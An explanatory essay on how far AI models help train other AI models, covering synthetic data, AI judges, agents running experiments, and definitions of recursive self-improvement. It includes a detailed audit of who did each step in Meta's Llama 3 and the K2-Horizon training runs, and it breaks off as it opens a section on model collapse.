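# Is AI training AI? How far it had gone by early 2024, how far it has gone since, and how to judge a tipping point

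## What it means to say that AI trains AI

"AI trains AI" loosely describes using one AI model to build another, or a later version of itself. Wong (2024) reported in *Things Get Strange When AI Starts Training Itself* (The Atlantic, 16 February) that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Apple and OpenAI had all recently released research in which a model improved another model or itself. University groups had done the same.

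Wong traced the interest in using AI to train AI to two problems. Companies had already trained their models on most of the text on the internet, and the people they paid to rate answers were slow and inconsistent, and would cost more as the subject matter grew harder (a medical chatbot may need doctors to grade it). A model can write training text and grade answers for less.

But the article is more cautious than its headline. In the research Wong described, a human developer guided the process, the amounts of machine-written text were small, and an outside check, such as a known mathematical result or a win in a game, maintained quality. Rohan Taori, a computer scientist at Stanford, told him that the models in such cases were learning less from another AI than from the established facts behind the check. Human ratings remained crucial for subjective qualities such as a pleasant tone.

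*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on the subject. In the core of its sample, the number posted per quarter rose from fewer than ten in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The search favoured recent papers, so the true growth may be less steep. The phrase "AI trains AI" now covers so many practices that it is nearly useless unless the reader knows which work the AI did.

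### The stages of training a language model

We can follow a language model through its training using one school question. If three pencils cost 40 cents, how much do twelve cost? The answer is $1.60.

The first stage, pre-training, takes the most computing power. Engineers collect a very large amount of text from books, web pages and computer code, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The text includes many school worksheets, so the model learns the form of such questions and a fair amount of arithmetic. Researchers call the result a base model. A base model may well answer the pencil question, but it may also continue with a second question about erasers, because on a worksheet one question usually follows another.

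Post-training is everything that turns a base model into a useful assistant. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Wong illustrates this with a set of 100 maths questions and their correct solutions. After training on enough of these, the model answers the pencil question, probably showing its working.

The next stage is training on feedback. The model produces several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the software adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. Suppose two answers both arrive at $1.60, but one takes two clear lines and the other is hard to follow. A person marks the clear one as better. Thousands of such comparisons make up preference data. A separate model, called the reward model, learns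 from this data to score any answer, so people don't have to read them all. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The pencil question can also be graded more simply, by a few lines of code that compare the model's final figure with 1.60 and give a reward only when the two match. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and it works wherever there is a fixed check, such as a known answer or a program's tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits it with much of the jump in models' coding and mathematics that users noticed from early 2025. Verifiable rewards were already in use for narrow tasks when Wong wrote, but they have become far more important since.

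The last stage is evaluation. Developers give the model questions it has not seen before, such as one about fifteen pencils or a recipe scaled up for nine guests, and look for errors and bad habits. Evaluation does not change the weights directly. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model or go back and change the data, the rewards or the settings, and in practice they go back many times.

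### Four parts an AI can play

People used to do nearly all the intellectual work in these stages. An AI model can now take over some of it by supplying the training data, judging the answers, operating the training process, or deciding what to train and why.

AI can supply training data. An engineer who wants 10,000 variations on the pencil question, with solutions, can ask an existing model to write them. Such text is usually called synthetic data. By the time of Wong's article, Google DeepMind had used it to improve a model's mathematics and coding.

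A model can also do the paid rater's job of picking the clearer of two answers. The AI company Anthropic did this with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Meta's *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024) had a model score its own answers.

Operating the training process is a different job, which involves writing the training code, starting the run on a cluster of chips, noticing when it crashes, changing the settings and trying again. An agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, can do part of this. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a 2026 system called A-Evolve-Training, which spent four rounds testing training techniques on a model with 30 billion weights. It used the results of each round to change its next experiments, and the model's test scores rose modestly.

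Before any of this begins, somebody has chosen a goal, such as improving arithmetic rather than poetry, set a budget and picked the tests that will count as success. An agent can be very good at running experiments without making any of these choices. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay about its own use of its Claude models, makes the same distinction. It says that the company's engineers still supply the goal but often no longer need to supply the method, and that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents designed all the experiments on an open safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

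A small team in early 2024 might have trained a model on pencil questions this way. An engineer asks a strong model to write the 10,000 questions and solutions, then has a second model pick the better of each pair of answers that the new model gives. No person wrote a solution or rated an answer, so it is fair to say that AI trained the new model. Yet the engineer wrote the code, launched the run and ended it when the scores stopped improving. She also chose the subject, the strong model, the judge's instructions and the number of rounds. "AI trains AI" is true here of the data and the judging, but the engineer ran the process and made the decisions, and no machine was pursuing a plan of its own.

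Each part also comes in degrees. The engineer might write twenty seed questions for the strong model to copy, or read one judgement in every hundred. Chen and colleagues sort the literature partly by how much of this checking remains. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, software or a model generates the signal for improvement while people audit the results and control release. At the far end, the system produces, approves and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers belong in the middle, but this may not hold for the most advanced work, which happens inside companies, because outsiders see only what those companies publish. Chen and colleagues also point out that their classification takes the objective as given. A system could therefore be at the far end of their scale even though people had decided what it was for, so the question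 of who decides has to be considered separately.

### Precedents

AI was already helping to improve AI before chatbots. Programs that play chess and Go improved by playing against themselves, millions of times in the case of chess. They generated their own practice data, and the rules of the game determined who had won. In automated design search, one neural network looks for a better layout for another. Thomas Woodside's 2022 post, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, cites 2016 work for both techniques. It also includes less obvious help, such as AI control of data-centre cooling, which makes it cheaper to train larger models. His later public list for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), had 39 entries when it was last updated on 2 October 2023. One entry, from Meta, concerns a language model that generated and filtered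 training data for a stronger one. In another, a model gives feedback on its own output. Others describe GPT-4 searching for network designs and a group at the University of Texas at Austin using language models to help automate machine-learning experiments. So there were attempts to automate part of the operating work before 2024, although helping with an experiment requires much less of a model than running a training job alone.

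### Recursive self-improvement

Discussions of AI training AI often turn to the larger idea of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do that work better. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as an AI that creates a better AI, which then creates an even better one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

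The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed over time. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists definitions by date, and the early ones are narrow. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, applied it to a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Today's language models fit that description poorly because their abilities lie in billions of weights, which neither the developers nor the model can read and edit the way a programmer edits source code.

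Researchers who want a system that rewrites itself therefore tend to leave the model unchanged and let an agent rewrite the code around it. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, records this as a current use of the term among builders of software agents and lists several loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one of those loops, AIDE², which was built at the company Weco AI and shows how far AI training AI has gone in the narrow sense. One agent proposes a rewrite of another agent's code. The system runs the rewritten agent on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, averages its scores on data the agent never saw, and keeps the rewrite only if the average beats the best so far. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites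 and kept seven. The average rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

These gains are real, and on four outside benchmarks the final agent also matched or beat the human-built one. But the recursion is weaker than the title implies. People chose the tasks, the budget and the rule for keeping a rewrite. More importantly, the human-built agent, not the improved ones, proposed the rewrites throughout the main run. When the researchers had an improved agent propose them instead, it also found rewrites worth keeping, but the results were too noisy and further runs too expensive to show that it did the job better than the human-built agent. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the improved agent is better at making improvements, which is what the word "recursive" adds.

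Other writers use the term much more widely. Woodside opens his 2022 post by saying that recursive self-improvement "is already here", though he immediately grants that his examples need people to make them work and that people set the pace. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later Anthropic reserved it for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls full autonomy the "maximalist" version and a compounding speedup in the laboratories' productivity the "prosaic" one. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the usage so confused that they and their co-authors avoided the term as a technical one in a paper on the economics of the subject. Their note for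 METR (2026) explains that some people mean any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or growth that needs no people.

Depending on the definition, then, recursive self-improvement started in 2016, is happening in laboratories now, or has not begun. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that computer systems have improved themselves for decades, and that the hard part is research good enough to produce a more powerful successor. He is right that the wide sense sets a very low bar. But the strict sense has a weakness too, because it draws attention to a final moment that may never be visible, and someone waiting for full autonomy could miss most of the change that comes before it. Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*,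 a post from the period of GPT-4, describes a gradual route on which researchers hand each new generation of models a larger share of the work, and progress speeds up well before any model can do all of it.

Salvaggio also questions what the "self" refers to. When a strong model writes pencil questions for a weak one, AI has trained AI, but the strong model is no better than before, so neither model has improved itself. For a loop to exist, whatever did the improving must get better as a result, and a single training run cannot show that.

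### The order of checks

The four parts and the loop give a reader something to look for in a particular case. The early checks mostly need a published paper and some patience; the later ones need experiments, or figures that only the companies hold. Each check also needs a date, since an answer for January to March 2024 may be wrong for late 2026. A sensible order is:

1. List the pieces of work in the training run, and write down who did each.
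2. Find out who wrote the training data, including any human examples that the AI started from.
3. Find out whether people, an AI model or a fixed check judged the answers.
4. See whether the gains continue when developers repeat the procedure with the improved model.
5. Test whether an agent can run a training job, and note what help it gets.
6. Read the laboratories' own figures on AI's share of the work, and establish what they count.
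7. Only then ask about a tipping point, a threshold after which AI's contribution changes the course of AI progress.

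## Listing the work in a training run and who did it

The audit starts with a list of every piece of work in the run, from setting the budget to releasing the model. For each item, the list records who or what did the work and who decided how it would be done. The work may be done by people, an AI model, or ordinary software, meaning programs that follow rules people wrote, such as a script that deletes duplicate web pages. Whoever decides how the work is done often isn't the one who does it. For example, a model can grade a billion web pages against a standard that one engineer wrote.

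Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, is a good worked example because Meta trained it around early 2024 and later described the run at length. The first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, came out in April 2024. Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 3* noted that they came with a model card (a short fact sheet) and only the promise of a research paper. Meta published that paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in July, along with a flagship model with 405 billion weights. The paper does not date the individual steps, and its results are for the July models, so some of the post-training it describes probably took place after March.

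The filled-in list for Llama 3 looks like this.

| Work | Who or what did it | Who decided how |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and budget | People | People |
| Architecture | People | People |
| Data collection and filtering | Ordinary software, with Llama 2 and smaller models grading quality | People, who wrote the rules and the quality standard |
| Data mix | Small test models and a topic classifier supplied the evidence | People |
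| Scaling experiments | Ordinary software trained the small models and fitted the curves | People |
| Operating the cluster | Ordinary software, with occasional help from engineers | People, who wrote the recovery tools |
| Written examples | Mostly AI models, with some human writing and editing | People |
| Preference labels | People | People |
| Choice of checkpoints | Ordinary software scored and averaged the candidates | People |
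| Evaluation | Ordinary software and human raters | People |
| Safety testing | Experts, volunteers and paid annotators, with AI models writing some attacks and judging some results | People |
| Release | People | People |

### Planning the run and choosing the data

Meta chose to train the flagship with 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as it had used for the largest Llama 2 model. To keep training stable, the team used a standard network design instead of a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. It chose a fairly simple post-training method for similar reasons. Meta presents all of these as its researchers' own design choices.

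The team chose the flagship's size by experiment. It trained many small models, from 40 million to 16 billion weights, at a range of computing budgets, and noted which size did best at each. It then fitted a curve to the results and extended it to the full budget. According to the curve, the best model would have 402 billion weights and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The results also showed that being slightly off the best size would make little difference to performance, so the team settled on 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens. Software calculated a recommended size, and people chose one close to it. Fitting a curve to measurements is very different from having an AI system plan its successor, although both could be called "automated model design".

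Data filtering is the first item where an AI model did a substantial part of the work, though ordinary software still did much of it. Scripts removed duplicate pages, for instance, and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The team checked the results by hand and found that deleting repeated lines also removed good text, but it kept the rule because test scores rose.

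To judge quality, however, the team used the previous generation of its own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that engineers described what a good document was and told the chat version of Llama 2 to decide whether each page in a training set met the description. They then trained DistilRoberta, a far smaller model that needs less compute, on those verdicts to score the documents. The classifiers that picked out web pages with mathematics and code also learned from Llama 2's labels, and a Llama 2-based classifier ranked the non-English text. So in this run an older model helped choose what a newer one would learn from, at a scale no team of human readers could have managed. Meta's team set the standard it applied, tested the filters against each other and chose between them. Meta does not report how many documents the Llama 2-based filters removed, so their effect on the finished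 model is hard to judge.

The team settled the proportions of the data in a similar way. A classifier sorted web pages by subject so that engineers could cut back on what the web has too much of, such as arts and entertainment. The team then trained small models on different mixes to predict how a large one would do on each. The resulting mix was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. Engineers still adjusted it during the run, raising the share of non-English text and mathematics, adding more recent web pages and cutting back on material that had turned out to be poor.

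### Automation without AI direction

Meta trained the flagship on a cluster of up to 16,000 linked chips, and a fault in a single chip could force the whole job to restart. According to the paper, the job stopped 466 times over 54 days of pre-training; 47 of these stops were planned and 419 were not. Confirmed or suspected hardware trouble caused about 78% of the unplanned stops. The chips themselves were the largest source, with 268 stops, which is 64% of the unplanned total, although the paper's text gives 58.7%. Engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times. Automation handled the rest, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

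On these figures, software handled over 99% of the interruptions, but that doesn't show that AI was running its own training in 2024. The software consisted of a job scheduler, a system that saved the model's state at intervals and restarted from the last saved copy, and a monitoring library that recorded traffic between chips and cut off stalled transfers. Engineers had written these tools for faults they expected. Meta describes no language model that reads an error log, weighs two explanations and chooses a remedy.

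Automation means a task gets done without a person doing it. AI direction means an AI model chooses what to do next, including in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The 54 days show a great deal of automation and no AI direction. The three manual interventions were presumably for problems the tools could not handle. People also steered the run at other times, since some of the planned stops were for operators to change the configuration or the dataset. An agent directing the run would have had to make such decisions itself.

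Meta's count of three includes only "significant" interventions during a 54-day window. Meta does not report how many hours engineers spent watching the run or building the tools beforehand, and the work done beforehand may be why the run itself needed little manual effort.

### Who wrote the examples and who labelled them

Post-training went through six rounds. In each, paid annotators compared answers from the current models, the team trained a reward model on their choices, and the models wrote new examples for the next stage of training. For a typical prompt from an annotator, the model wrote 10 to 30 answers and the reward model picked the best. Meta says most of the training data from this process was model-generated. It included more than 2.7 million coding examples, about a million of which had passed automatic checks, such as running the code. In the set used to teach languages other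 than English, human annotations made up 2.4%, model answers to human prompts 18.8%, reasoning data translated from English 34.6%, and existing language datasets 44.2%.

The work on code shows that people were in charge of all this text. The team had earlier versions of Llama 3 mark coding answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Scores on later tests went down because the filter had thrown out too many answers to difficult prompts, which the model needed most. The team then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, and the scores recovered. The AI judge applied its instructions throughout, while people noticed that the instructions were making the model worse and changed the procedure.

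Humans still produced the preference labels. Annotators held conversations with the models and, at each turn, chose between answers from two different models and marked how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the answer they chose to improve it. About 82% of the comparisons covered general English, with the rest divided between coding, reasoning and tools, and other languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these shares but no total, although it mentions "millions of human instructions and preference judgments". Meta reports in the April model card that the fine-tuning data included over 10 million human-annotated examples.

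For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons and used them alongside about 1.5 million from outside datasets. The Llama 3 figure is about seven times the number Meta collected for Llama 2, but it covers human-annotated examples of every kind, so it does not show that the number of comparisons grew sevenfold. It is still evidence that AI had not replaced human labellers by early 2024.

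People had by then largely moved from writing answers to judging them. At Meta, this shift happened during work on Llama 2. Meta's contractors wrote 27,540 example answers for the model before the company stopped collecting them. The team had compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and was surprised to find that the model's were often just as good, so it decided to spend more of its annotation budget on having people compare answers. Counting only written examples would therefore suggest that AI was replacing people in 2023, even though people provided more than a million preference labels for the same model.

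Teaching Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine was one exception to this division of labour. Meta relied mainly on human annotators, who judged or corrected individual messages within a conversation. Before that, it trained the model on model-written examples to give it a basic ability and save the annotators some editing.

### From checkpoints to release

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The Llama 3 team usually used the best-scoring checkpoint from one round to generate the answers for the next, and at several stages it averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. Software did the arithmetic, but people decided to average the weights and chose the tests used to compare checkpoints.

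Software also scored the standard benchmarks. Meta used human raters to judge qualities such as tone and verbosity by comparing models on about 7,000 prompts. It had already cited such rankings when it announced the April models. The team that built the models could not see these prompts, and only researchers outside that team could run the comparisons. A separate group prepared the pre-training data and had strong incentives to keep test questions out of it. Meta calls such organisational decisions pivotal and notes that technical papers rarely discuss them. They are easy to leave out of an audit because diagrams of the training process don't show them, but the test scores would be much weaker evidence without them.

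People and AI models both did safety work. Annotators supplied most of the safety training data, and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and child safety tried to provoke harmful answers. In one study, 62 volunteers from inside Meta attempted a simulated cyberattack with and without the model's help. In another, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and experts graded the plans. AI models wrote additional hostile prompts, and Llama 3 70B judged how persuasive the tested models were in simulated phishing conversations. Meta's staff then reviewed the results and released the model weights.

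### Why "AI did 90% of it" needs a unit

Once the table is complete, it is tempting to turn it into a single percentage. Preference labelling shows why that rarely works. The average prompt in Llama 3's preference data was 44.5 tokens long and the average answer 284. The annotator wrote the prompt and two models answered it, so if we leave the annotators' edits aside,

AI's share of the text = (2 × 284) ÷ (2 × 284 + 44.5) ≈ 93%.

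We can also count judgements. People made every one of the comparisons, so

AI's share of the judgements = 0%.

Both figures are correct and describe the same stage of the same run. The second is more informative here because the stage was meant to find out which answers people preferred. The first doesn't show progress, since AI's share of the text was already 94% a year earlier in Llama 2's preference data, where prompts averaged 31.4 tokens and answers averaged 234.1.

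Counting labour hours would give another answer. Only people's hours are recorded, so all the recorded labour is human. One could instead estimate how long people would have needed to do the model's share, but the result would depend heavily on the estimate. It is doubtful that anyone would have paid people to write 2.7 million coding examples. If not, some of the hours counted as saved would never have been worked.

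Computing power has the opposite problem, because the machine share is always close to 100%. Meta's April model card reports 7.7 million chip-hours for pre-training the two smaller models, and machines did all of that arithmetic. This count doesn't show who supplied the data or made the choices. It would be more useful to count only the computing that models used to write and grade training data. That would still differ from a count of text, because the team discarded between 9 and 29 of the model's answers for each one it kept.

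Decisions seem the fairest unit, but they are the hardest to count. The reward model chose the best answer to each prompt, so if each of those choices counts as a decision, AI made the great majority of the decisions in this part of the run. If only choices that shape the procedure count, such as how many answers to generate, which prompts to use, or whether to use a reward model, people made the ones that Meta describes. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines concerns these larger decisions, and AI's share of the individual choices could rise to 99.9% without changing who makes them.

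A claim about AI's share of a training run therefore needs to specify a stage and a unit, as in "models wrote 93% of the text in the preference data." No one can check a claim like "AI did 93% of the training," because it specifies neither.

### The same list in 2026

Few developers publish enough for others to repeat this exercise on a recent model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually full account of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The team released the weights, 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs, and the code. Outsiders can therefore check much of the account against these materials, which nobody could do with Meta's description of its data.

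The entry for the training text has changed most, because AI has moved from helping to select the text to writing a large amount of it. Most of the model-written text Meta describes for Llama 3 was for post-training, where the quantities are small. The K2 team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, about two-thirds of the amount used to pre-train Llama 3's flagship model.

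It is less clear how large a share this makes. The K2 flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and four of the smaller models on about 22 trillion. The headline figure of 10 trillion is what the pipelines produced, so dividing it by either total assumes that each model saw all of it once. The sizes of the released files are no better a guide, because they don't show how often the training run used each file. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the released data, yet the team calls its mix "web-heavy".

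The entry for preference labels has changed too. In Llama 3, a reward model trained on human comparisons picked the answers. The K2 team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its flagship, for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. Each version worked on tasks in an environment such as a search engine, an isolated computer or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. For two of the smaller models, the team also built preference pairs from the model's own output, to stop them from getting stuck in repetitive loops. In 2024, "preference data" usually suggested that a person had chosen between two answers, but readers can no longer safely assume that.

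People may still have done some of the labelling for K2-Horizon by writing the known answers or tests that a verifier needs to check against. People also still take part in evaluation. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek thanks human testers for their feedback on what its models can do.

Other entries have changed less than the terms used for them imply. The K2 team chose its data mix based on predicted benchmark scores at full scale, much as Meta had used small models to forecast how large ones would perform. The K2 team merged its five specialist models into one by combining their weights, which took a few minutes. It then looked for remaining weaknesses and trained the model on examples aimed at them. Meta had also averaged models and adjusted its data between rounds, and both teams did the merging with ordinary software.

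The team also describes making the larger decisions itself, as Meta's team did when its coding filter caused problems. When the researchers applied their recipe for mathematics to the smallest model, training went wrong because the model's outputs lost their variety, so they switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. They also adjusted the post-training recipe to each model's size.

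In 2026, though, "we" in a technical report is weaker evidence that people did the work than it was in 2024. Researchers now have AI write much of their code, and an agent may have suggested the fix or run the experiment that supported it. Unless a report says what the researchers did and what their tools did, the entry should read "people, with unknown help from AI". The K2 team claims these decisions as its own, but the audit can't measure how much advice the team took from a model.

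The two runs also come from different kinds of organisation. Meta could afford millions of human annotations, while a university institute may use synthetic text and automatic checks partly because they cost less. Some of the change in the table might therefore have appeared even if both had trained their models in the same year.

### What closed laboratories leave blank

Meta and the K2 team both published their models' weights. The companies behind many of the strongest models do not, and there is soon too little information to continue the audit for these models. In July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* noted that little was publicly known about even the size of Claude 3 or GPT-4, then among the leading models. Without knowing a model's size or how much text it trained on, an outsider cannot calculate what share of that text AI wrote or what share of the computing went into producing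 the AI-written text.

By 2026, even developers who released their weights still rarely disclosed how they had trained their models. The K2 team writes that such releases seldom include the data, the intermediate states or the decisions behind the models, and that they disclose the pipelines that built the data least often. Some laboratories that also keep their weights private now publish figures for how much of their code AI writes, but those figures don't fill in the rows on data, labelling or cluster operation. An auditor would also need the number of human comparisons, the amount of synthetic text used in the run, and a record of when and why engineers stepped in.

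Where a company has not published these, the entry should read "not disclosed" rather than be filled in from Llama 3 or K2-Horizon. A laboratory with better models has more capable AI to use in its own work, and possibly more money for human experts, so AI's share of the work there could be higher or lower than it was for the open models.

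## Checking who wrote the training data

AI models wrote a large part of the training text for both Llama 3 and K2-Horizon. An auditor of such data has to find out which model wrote the text, what people gave that model to start from, and who decided what to keep. It also helps to know where the model got its own abilities, but the auditor often has to ask another company, which may not answer.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

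*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that several later projects adopted. The researchers wanted to teach GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program then drew eight instructions, usually six written by people and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.

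Next, GPT-3 wrote examples for each new instruction, with an answer and, where the task needed one, an input. This worked poorly for tasks that ask for a label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence, so few examples contained an error. The researchers fixed this by having the model choose the label first and then write a sentence to match.

Ordinary software rejected any instruction whose wording was too close to one already in the pool, any that mentioned images or graphs, and any examples that gave different answers to the same input. The remaining instructions joined the pool, and the loop began again. The loop ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

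The filters could not detect wrong answers. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Every part was valid in just 54% of the examples. Even so, GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a scale that measures overlap with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8.

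Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should. It improved a lot by training on its own answers, even though many were wrong. Most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, so they could teach it what a response should look like. The procedure probably brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. In human ratings, the gains had almost levelled off by 16,000 instructions. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the answers, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new versions did 10% better on the same tasks.

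### Copying a stronger model

That last experiment is an example of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* this way at Stanford in March. They gave the same 175 seed tasks to text-davinci-003 and got back 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours and cost less than $100. Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

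Alpaca showed how cheaply one model can acquire another's abilities, but not that it can surpass the model it learned from. The comparison between the two used one set of everyday requests, such as writing emails, and Taori and colleagues warned that it was limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also learned to give short answers like text-davinci-003's, and it made factual errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The training examples contained only what text-davinci-003 could write, so any further ability had to come from LLaMA's pre-training.

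People wrote 175 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples, or 0.3%. That figure leaves out the human work that contributed to Alpaca through the two models used to make it. OpenAI had developed the line of models that included text-davinci-003 with human annotations and users' requests, and LLaMA had learned from text mostly written by people.

The term "synthetic instruction data" also covers data in which a model wrote the instructions and people wrote the answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with web pages written by people and had a model write an instruction that each page could plausibly answer. The model then picked the best pairs for training. After two rounds, the resulting model beat every other LLaMA-based model that had not used distillation on a public leaderboard.

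### Synthetic data around early 2024

By early 2024, developers were also using synthetic text in pre-training, and the best-known examples were Microsoft's phi models. Phi-1.5, from 2023, had 1.3 billion weights and learned mostly from textbook-style text written by a model, yet it matched the scores of much larger models. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) questioned the explanation for this in *Rephrasing the Web*. Microsoft had disclosed little about how it used GPT-3.5 to generate billions of tokens of text, so outsiders could not tell whether phi did well because the text was clear or because people had chosen topics close to the tests. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on synthetic corpora, the early recipe lacked variety because it relied on a single template, and later phi models went back to including selected web pages.

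Maini and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to paraphrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, while keeping their content. They trained models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, which cut the computing needed for pre-training to about a third. On eight general tests, a model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 49.4%, against 47.4% for one trained only on the original pages. Doubling the amount of original text did not help.

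On specialised subjects such as science and medicine, a model trained on far more real text did just as well, and Maini and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing cannot add "new knowledge". But training on paraphrases alone raised the score on a test of common misconceptions from 34.1% to 44.0%, and they suggest that Mistral may have corrected some misconceptions as it rewrote the pages. If so, the paraphrases did add a little of Mistral's knowledge.

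The threefold saving also leaves out the computing used for the rewriting, which took about 25,000 chip-hours. That is roughly four times the paper's estimate for training one of the small models, so rewriting would save computing overall only for a larger model or for several models trained on the same text. *RePro* (2025) later made a fairer comparison. It gave a model with about a billion weights enough extra training on selected original text to match the computing used for rewriting. The model trained on rewritten text still did better in all five categories of task.

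People made the main choices in *Rephrasing the Web*. They selected the web collection, the teacher model, the styles of paraphrase and the one-to-one mix of original and rephrased text. They refined the prompt by comparing outputs from smaller models with GPT-4's, and they limited each passage to 300 tokens because the models tended to lose information when they rewrote longer ones. Models trained without the original pages predicted several kinds of real text much worse, probably because the paraphrases were too tidy.

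### What "98% synthetic" means

In June 2024, NVIDIA reported that models had written more than 98% of the data used to "align" (here, post-train) its new model (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). The first teacher was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. It wrote questions on about 3,000 topics, some of which staff had collected by hand. A model then wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in three-turn conversations, and NVIDIA discarded those that a reward model scored low. NVIDIA also mixed in real users' requests, which were harder than the synthetic ones.

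People annotated about 20,000 items. Half were examples for supervised fine-tuning, and half were ratings used to train the reward model. The ratings affected far more than 10,000 items, because the reward model was then used to filter the conversations and rank most of the synthetic preference data.

The 98% also applies to a small part of the training. The main post-training sets total about 1.46 million examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is about 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of the nine trillion NVIDIA used for pre-training. The pre-training data came from web pages, news, books, scientific papers and code.

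As with Llama 3, people directed the training even though a high share of the data was synthetic. NVIDIA's staff chose the kinds of task, wrote the prompts and the personalities for the simulated users, and set the minimum score for keeping a conversation. They picked Mixtral because it was strong and had a permissive licence. When training on many skills at once caused conflicts, especially in coding, they split the fine-tuning into two stages.

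NVIDIA also reports that the student overtook its teacher, and the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* concludes that a teacher "does not impose a ceiling". The report explains that NVIDIA's unfinished base model already outperformed the base model underneath Mixtral. Mixtral's examples taught NVIDIA's model to behave as an assistant, but its advantage came from pre-training. NVIDIA then used the improved assistant to write the next batch of examples, a kind of loop that needs its own check. So a student can beat its teacher if it also learns from something else, such as better pre-training, a fixed test of correctness or a filter based on human ratings, but distillation alone gives little reason to expect this.

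### Model collapse

If each model learns from text that the previous one wrote, errors can build up over generations. Researchers call this model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* after an earlier version in 2023.

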